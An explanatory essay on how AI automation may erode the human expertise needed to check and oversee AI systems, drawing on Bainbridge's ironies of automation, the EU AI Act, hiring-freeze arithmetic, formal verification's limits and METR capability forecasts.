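An accountant who uses AI to prepare tax returns is still responsible for them. She has to notice when a return is wrong, for instance because the AI has left out a client's foreign income. If the AI proposes reorganizing the client's business to save tax, she has to judge whether the plan would survive an audit. If the software fails on the day of the deadline, she has to finish the return herself. AI oversight, which means checking, correcting and if necessary stopping what an AI system does, requires all of these abilities. Accountants have so far acquired them largely by preparing returns, which is the work that AI is taking over.

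### Automation leaves people the hardest tasks

The psychologist Bainbridge (1983) raised the same concern about industrial plants and aircraft in *Ironies of Automation*. Engineers automated whatever they could and left the rest to operators, who mostly had to watch the automatic system and take over when it failed.

Taking over from an automated system is harder than ordinary work because something has usually gone wrong by then, and operators who only watch lose the skill to do it. Someone who controls a plant by hand every day can move it smoothly to a new setting with a few adjustments, while someone out of practice overshoots and then overcorrects. Operators also forget how the plant behaves, which they can learn only by acting on it and seeing the result. They also need to know what the plant has been doing recently. Operators who worked by hand sometimes came in up to half an hour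 before their shift to get a feel for this, but there is no time for that in an emergency.

Monitoring a computer is also difficult because even highly motivated people can't keep looking for a rare event for more than about half an hour. And if engineers installed the computer because it decides faster and better than a person, an operator can't check each decision as the computer makes it, and can at most judge whether the decisions look acceptable overall.

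Bainbridge reported a concern that automated plants were "riding on" the skills of former manual operators, and that later operators would lack those skills. Operators of the most reliable automated systems may need the most training, because they rarely get to practice.

Bainbridge's paper is mainly an argument, but later evidence fits much of it. In *The ironies of automation... still going strong at 30?* (2012), Baxter, Rooksby and colleagues reviewed three domains that depend on complex technology and found that the ironies persisted. In 2014, the NASA researcher Stephen Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a flight simulator without the automation they normally used. The pilots could still control the plane fairly well, but many had trouble with mental tasks, such as keeping track of their position without the map display. They had learned to fly by hand years earlier, so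 the test can't show how well pilots who never learned would cope. After Polish clinics introduced AI, their doctors found fewer growths when working without it, though a Norwegian trial found no clear loss.

An accountant can spend an afternoon on a doubtful return, so she doesn't need a pilot's fast reactions or constant watchfulness. She still needs the knowledge that Bainbridge thought people gain only through practice.

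### What European law expects

The EU's AI Act requires similar abilities of people who oversee "high-risk" systems, such as those that employers use to select staff. Under *Article 14*, companies must design these systems so that overseers can understand a system's limits, spot anomalies and interpret its output correctly. Overseers must also be able to override or stop the system and stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much. When a system identifies someone from biometric data such as a face, at least two competent people must normally confirm the match before anyone acts on it.

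The European Commission's *Article 26* separately requires organizations that use the systems to assign oversight to people with the "necessary competence, training and authority". Neither duty applies yet. Lawmakers postponed the start from August 2026 to December 2027 for systems in fields such as employment and education, and to August 2028 for systems inside regulated products, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas' summary, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*.

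The two articles tell organizations to use competent people but don't specify who should train them. For now, organizations can recruit people who learned the work before AI did it. Warning overseers about over-reliance on AI is a weak safeguard because it doesn't help someone who can't tell that an answer is wrong.

### More work to check

The need for people who can judge AI's work seems to be growing, at least in science. *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 637 American and British scientists for Google and MIT, who said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average. About 41 percent said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, and about 25 percent said it had shrunk. Many spent substantial time checking AI's output. The paper concludes that as AI speeds up some stages of research, the bottleneck moves to experiments and checking.

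Part of that bottleneck is equipment. A biologist with forty AI-generated hypotheses may need more laboratory time, but also needs judgment to choose which four to test. *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) gives some evidence that scientists apply such judgment selectively. It analyzes over half a million ChatGPT messages from 1,819 academic scientists, who followed up on about a third of their requests to ask for clarification, checks or revisions. Within the same type of task, they followed up more often when the request required more expertise. The messages don't show how often they checked an answer without telling ChatGPT.

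### A hiring freeze and the number of experts

A simple example shows how long a fall in junior hiring takes to affect the supply of people who can do this checking. Suppose a profession takes on 100 juniors a year, each junior needs ten years to become an expert, and experts work for 25 years before retiring. If $h_y$ is the number of juniors hired in year $y$, the number of experts at the end of year $t$ is

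$$E_t = \sum_{y=t-34}^{t-10} h_y.$$

With steady hiring, that is 25 groups of 100, or 2,500 experts. If employers hire nobody in years 1 to 5 and then go back to 100 a year, the number of experts stays the same for ten years, because the people who become experts in that time were hired before the freeze. In years 11 to 15, 100 experts retire each year and nobody replaces them, so the number falls to 2,000. It stays there for twenty years and recovers only in years 36 to 40, when the people who were never hired would have been retiring.

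The result depends heavily on how long training takes. The table varies the training time of people hired after the freeze and keeps everything else the same.

| Years of training after the freeze | Experts, year 10 | Year 15 | Year 20 | Year 35 | Year 40 | Year 45 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2,500 | 2,500 | 2,500 | 2,500 | 2,500 | 2,500 |
| 10 | 2,500 | 2,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 | 2,500 | 2,500 |
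| 15 | 2,500 | 2,000 | 1,500 | 1,500 | 2,000 | 2,500 |

If AI halved the time it takes to become an expert, the first people hired after the freeze would be ready just in time to prevent the shortage. If AI slowed learning by half, the shortage would be twice as deep. Customer service agents reached their usual speed several times faster with AI, but nobody has shown that AI speeds up training that takes ten years.

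A complete freeze is also much harsher than what has happened. Junior hiring at American firms that adopted AI fell by about a quarter. A cut of that size across a whole profession for five years would leave 2,375 experts, a loss of 5 percent that most employers might hardly notice. If hiring never recovered, the number would keep falling until year 35, then level off at 1,875.

### The case for preventing the shortage now

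The best argument for acting early is that by the time anyone notices a shortage, it's too late to prevent it. Suppose the profession in the example makes up for its freeze by hiring an extra 100 juniors a year for five years. If it starts as soon as the freeze ends, the number of experts is back to 2,500 by year 20. If it waits until experts become scarce in year 11, the shortage lasts until year 25.

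Individual employers have little reason to start training experts early, because a rival can hire away the people they train. For a profession, training too few experts is also a worse mistake than training too many, because it can't get people with ten years of practice in less than ten years, however much it spends. Training too many wastes some money, and some young people spend years on a skill they use less than they hoped.

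This argument assumes that demand for experts in the 2030s will be roughly what it is today, that people can't learn much faster than they do now, and that they learn mainly from junior work that AI is removing. The last assumption seems sound for surgery and software development but doubtful for bank tellers. The argument also assumes that hiring will fall sharply or for a long time, since a brief, partial dip would do little damage.

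### The case that AI will reduce the need for experts

Perhaps people will need less expertise because computers will do more of the checking. The clearest example is formal verification, in which someone writes down what a program must do as a mathematical statement, and a proof checker confirms every step of a proof that the program does it. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argues that this suits AI well because the checker, a small program that people have verified, rejects any invalid proof, however many mistakes the AI makes while writing it.

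Formal verification used to be too expensive for most software. Verifying seL4, an operating system core with about 8,700 lines of code, took experts 20 person-years. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties for 123 widely used software libraries. In mathematics, experts spent months checking the 1995 proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) describes how Claude, working largely without help, took 11 days to write a version that a computer could check.

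If tools like these reduced the number of experts a profession needed by a fifth, 2,000 would be enough and the freeze in the example would do no harm.

But the proofs are narrower than the phrase "formally verified" suggests. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), Claude's proofs for the 123 libraries show that particular test programs won't crash on inputs under 64 megabytes, in a simplified model of one kind of computer. They don't show that the libraries give the right answers.

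Someone also has to decide what to prove. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) describes an experiment in which researchers gave an AI system the deliberately false statement that if $3^x = 5$, then $3^{x+2} = 51$ (the right answer is 45). The AI translated it into formal language but added the assumption that $x$ is a whole number. No whole number satisfies $3^x = 5$, and anything follows from an impossible assumption, so a proof checker would accept a proof of the false statement.

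In another test that Tolmach and Klaus cite, AI models' formal descriptions of real software systems scored nearly 100 percent for correct syntax but only about 46 percent for matching the code. In a third, AI judges missed a quarter of the errors in formal statements that other AI models had written. Tolmach and Klaus work for a company that sells verification, so they have an interest in saying that customers still need experts. But Keles (2026), who is optimistic about the technology, also notes in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* that verified systems can still have bugs.

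The argument therefore assumes that people can state exactly what they want and that someone competent reviews the statement. That precision is realistic when the requirement is that a program must not crash, but nobody can write a complete formal definition of a fair contract or a sensible treatment plan. Where formal proofs do work, people must still choose the right property and check that the formal version expresses it, which is harder than much of the checking that the proofs replace. A profession might need fewer but better experts, who would be no easier to train.

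### The case that AI is changing too fast for a shortage to matter

If AI systems soon surpass human experts, a shortage that begins in 2033 may not matter. The most often quoted evidence for this view comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. METR measures an AI system's "time horizon", the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that the system completes half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that time horizons on METR's tasks, mostly in software, are doubling about every 3.6 months. Public models now have time horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

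Going from 27 hours to 2,000, roughly a year of full-time work, takes a little over six doublings. At 3.6 months per doubling, models would reach 2,000 hours in autumn 2028 and 20,000 hours, the length of the whole training period in the example, in autumn 2029. The first people who missed out on training because of the hiring decline that began in 2023 would not have become experts until four years later.

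Extrapolating this far is risky. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that 2-minute to 30-minute tasks were almost equally hard for AI. Moving from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was therefore much easier than moving from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases. The fast growth of earlier years partly reflects AI systems crossing that range. Current models are well past it, so this gives less reason to doubt the most recent growth.

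AI also performs worse on real work than on benchmarks. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares projections based on benchmarks with the length of tasks that AI completes 80 percent of the time inside AI companies. The projections are 33 times too long for OpenAI and 41 times too long for Google. A 33-fold gap is about five doublings, which would delay the forecast by only a year and a half if AI improved as fast on real work as on benchmarks. But Naam finds that the gap is growing, so the delay would be longer.

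The type of task matters more for oversight. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked AI models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff found none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Judging a plan is closer to these tasks than to fixing code that can be checked with tests.

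The argument that AI is moving too fast for training new experts to be worthwhile assumes that progress on checkable work will carry over to judgment, and that people will then be willing to let AI systems oversee each other. If AI's judgment does improve but people aren't willing, society will need overseers earlier, because AI will be doing more of the work while people are still responsible for it. Someone hired as a junior today would not be an expert until 2036, so the people overseeing AI in 2028 will be those who are already trained. A forecast of fast progress is therefore a better reason to protect existing experts' skills and shorten training than to do nothing.

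### Paying for apprentices

Governments can pay employers to take on trainees, but the result depends on what the money covers. Since 2017, large employers in England have had to pay 0.5 percent of their payroll above £3 million into an apprenticeship levy, which they can spend on training fees but not on wages. In the next academic year the number of new apprentices fell by about a quarter, from 495,000 to 376,000, and employers shifted from basic courses to higher-level ones, which often went to existing employees. Other rules changed at the same time, so the levy may not be the only cause, but it didn't guarantee more jobs for newcomers.

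AI has made it harder for firms to afford juniors' wages during training, rather than training fees. In 2009, economists comparing apprenticeships in Germany and Switzerland found that the average Swiss firm recovered its costs by the end of the apprenticeship and the average German firm did not. The main reasons were that Swiss firms gave apprentices more productive work and paid them less relative to skilled staff. If AI takes over the productive part of a junior's work, a subsidy has to replace the income the firm earned from it, as Singapore's refunds of wage costs do. Such subsidies are expensive, and some of the money will go to employers who would have hired the same people anyway.

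### Training that a whole profession pays for

Medical residency is another model. American hospitals employ new doctors as residents for at least three years, and Medicare, the federal health insurance program for older people, pays much of the cost. A hospital therefore doesn't lose its investment when a surgeon it trained goes to work elsewhere. But because taxpayers rather than the profession pay for this system, the supply of trained doctors depends partly on the federal budget. In 1997 Congress capped the number of posts that Medicare supports at most hospitals.

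German construction companies all pay into a fund that refunds part of apprentices' wages to the companies that train them, so a company that hires a worker away from a rival has already helped to pay for the training. The arrangement works because the government makes it binding on the whole industry. Accountancy and law could copy it more easily than software development, since they already license their members and could add a training charge to the license fee.

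Money alone would not make the training good. The surgical residents who got too little practice with robots were in well-funded posts at leading hospitals, so a profession would also have to specify what trainees must do themselves.

### Practice without AI

Bainbridge's remedy was to let operators control the plant by hand for a short period in each shift, or to have them practice on a simulator if that was impractical. Simulators cannot reproduce faults that nobody has foreseen, so operators need to learn general problem-solving strategies as well as responses to known faults.

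Office workers could do the same by working without AI for half a day a week, a tenth of their time. Suppose AI makes an accountant 25 percent more productive. Her output with the practice time, as a share of her output without it, is

$$\frac{0.9 \times 1.25 + 0.1 \times 1}{1.25} = 0.98.$$

When a worker spends a tenth of her time practicing without AI, the firm loses 2 percent of her output. The loss would be only 7.5 percent even if AI made her four times as productive, and it can never exceed 10 percent. Unaided practice is therefore one of the cheapest remedies for people who already know the work.

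The evidence that such practice works is indirect. The pilots had lost more of their skill at diagnosis and planning than of their control of the plane, which suggests that practice should concentrate on diagnosis and planning. The Norwegian doctors' results suggest that some professionals may not need practice at all. Half a day a week may be far too little for juniors, who have no earlier skill to maintain, and nobody has yet tested how much they need.

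### Employers that kept hiring juniors

Other employers besides Bank of America are still recruiting juniors. In September 2025 the internet company Cloudflare set a goal of hiring 1,111 interns in 2026. In February 2026 IBM said it would triple its entry-level hiring in the United States that year, and that it had rewritten the jobs to include less coding and more work with customers.

These announcements show that large companies that use AI can still see a reason to recruit juniors. But they are plans that the employers wanted to publicize, and internships last only a few months. The announcements haven't reversed the national trend.

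Under IBM's change, a junior who spends more time with customers may learn sooner what a client needs, which helps in judging an AI's plan, but may never learn to find errors in the AI's code. So the number of junior jobs isn't enough to tell whether employers are training future overseers.

### Who will oversee AI itself

AI safety researchers, who study how to keep AI systems under control and test them for dangerous abilities, do some of the most direct oversight of AI. Newcomers to the field often start by writing code for experiments, running tests and reading records of what an AI system did. AI can increasingly do this work. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026), OpenAI reported that its agents completed an estimated 46 percent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours in October, up from 23 percent in March. Those tasks came from all of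 the company's research, but safety researchers use much the same skills.

The division of labor resembles the one Bainbridge described. AI takes over the tasks whose results are easy to check, and people keep the ones that need judgment, such as deciding which test would reveal a danger. The METR researchers who rejected the AI-designed tests could do so because they had designed and run many tests themselves.

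A shortage would develop differently in AI oversight than in accounting, because the field is young and few of its experts are close to retirement. Suppose it has 200 experts, gains 50 a year, and needs only three years to train each one. After ten years it would have 700. If it hired no trainees for the first five years, the shortfall would begin in year 4, and after ten years the field would have 450 experts, more than a third fewer. There would also be more AI to oversee by then.

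The field has an advantage because some of its training has never depended on income from juniors' work. MATS, a program that pairs newcomers with established researchers for about three months, relies largely on donors, so it wouldn't lose its income, as a law firm would, if AI made newcomers' work worthless. The number of experienced researchers with time to teach limits how many people it can train.

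Some of the judgment is also hard to practice outside the AI companies. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR concluded progress was about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. Much of the confidential evidence was open to several interpretations, and experts at both organizations remained very unsure how to combine it. The published version omits most of the evidence METR found most informative, which Anthropic removed to avoid helping competitors. Researchers elsewhere, including those still in training, therefore can't practice drawing a conclusion from the same evidence.
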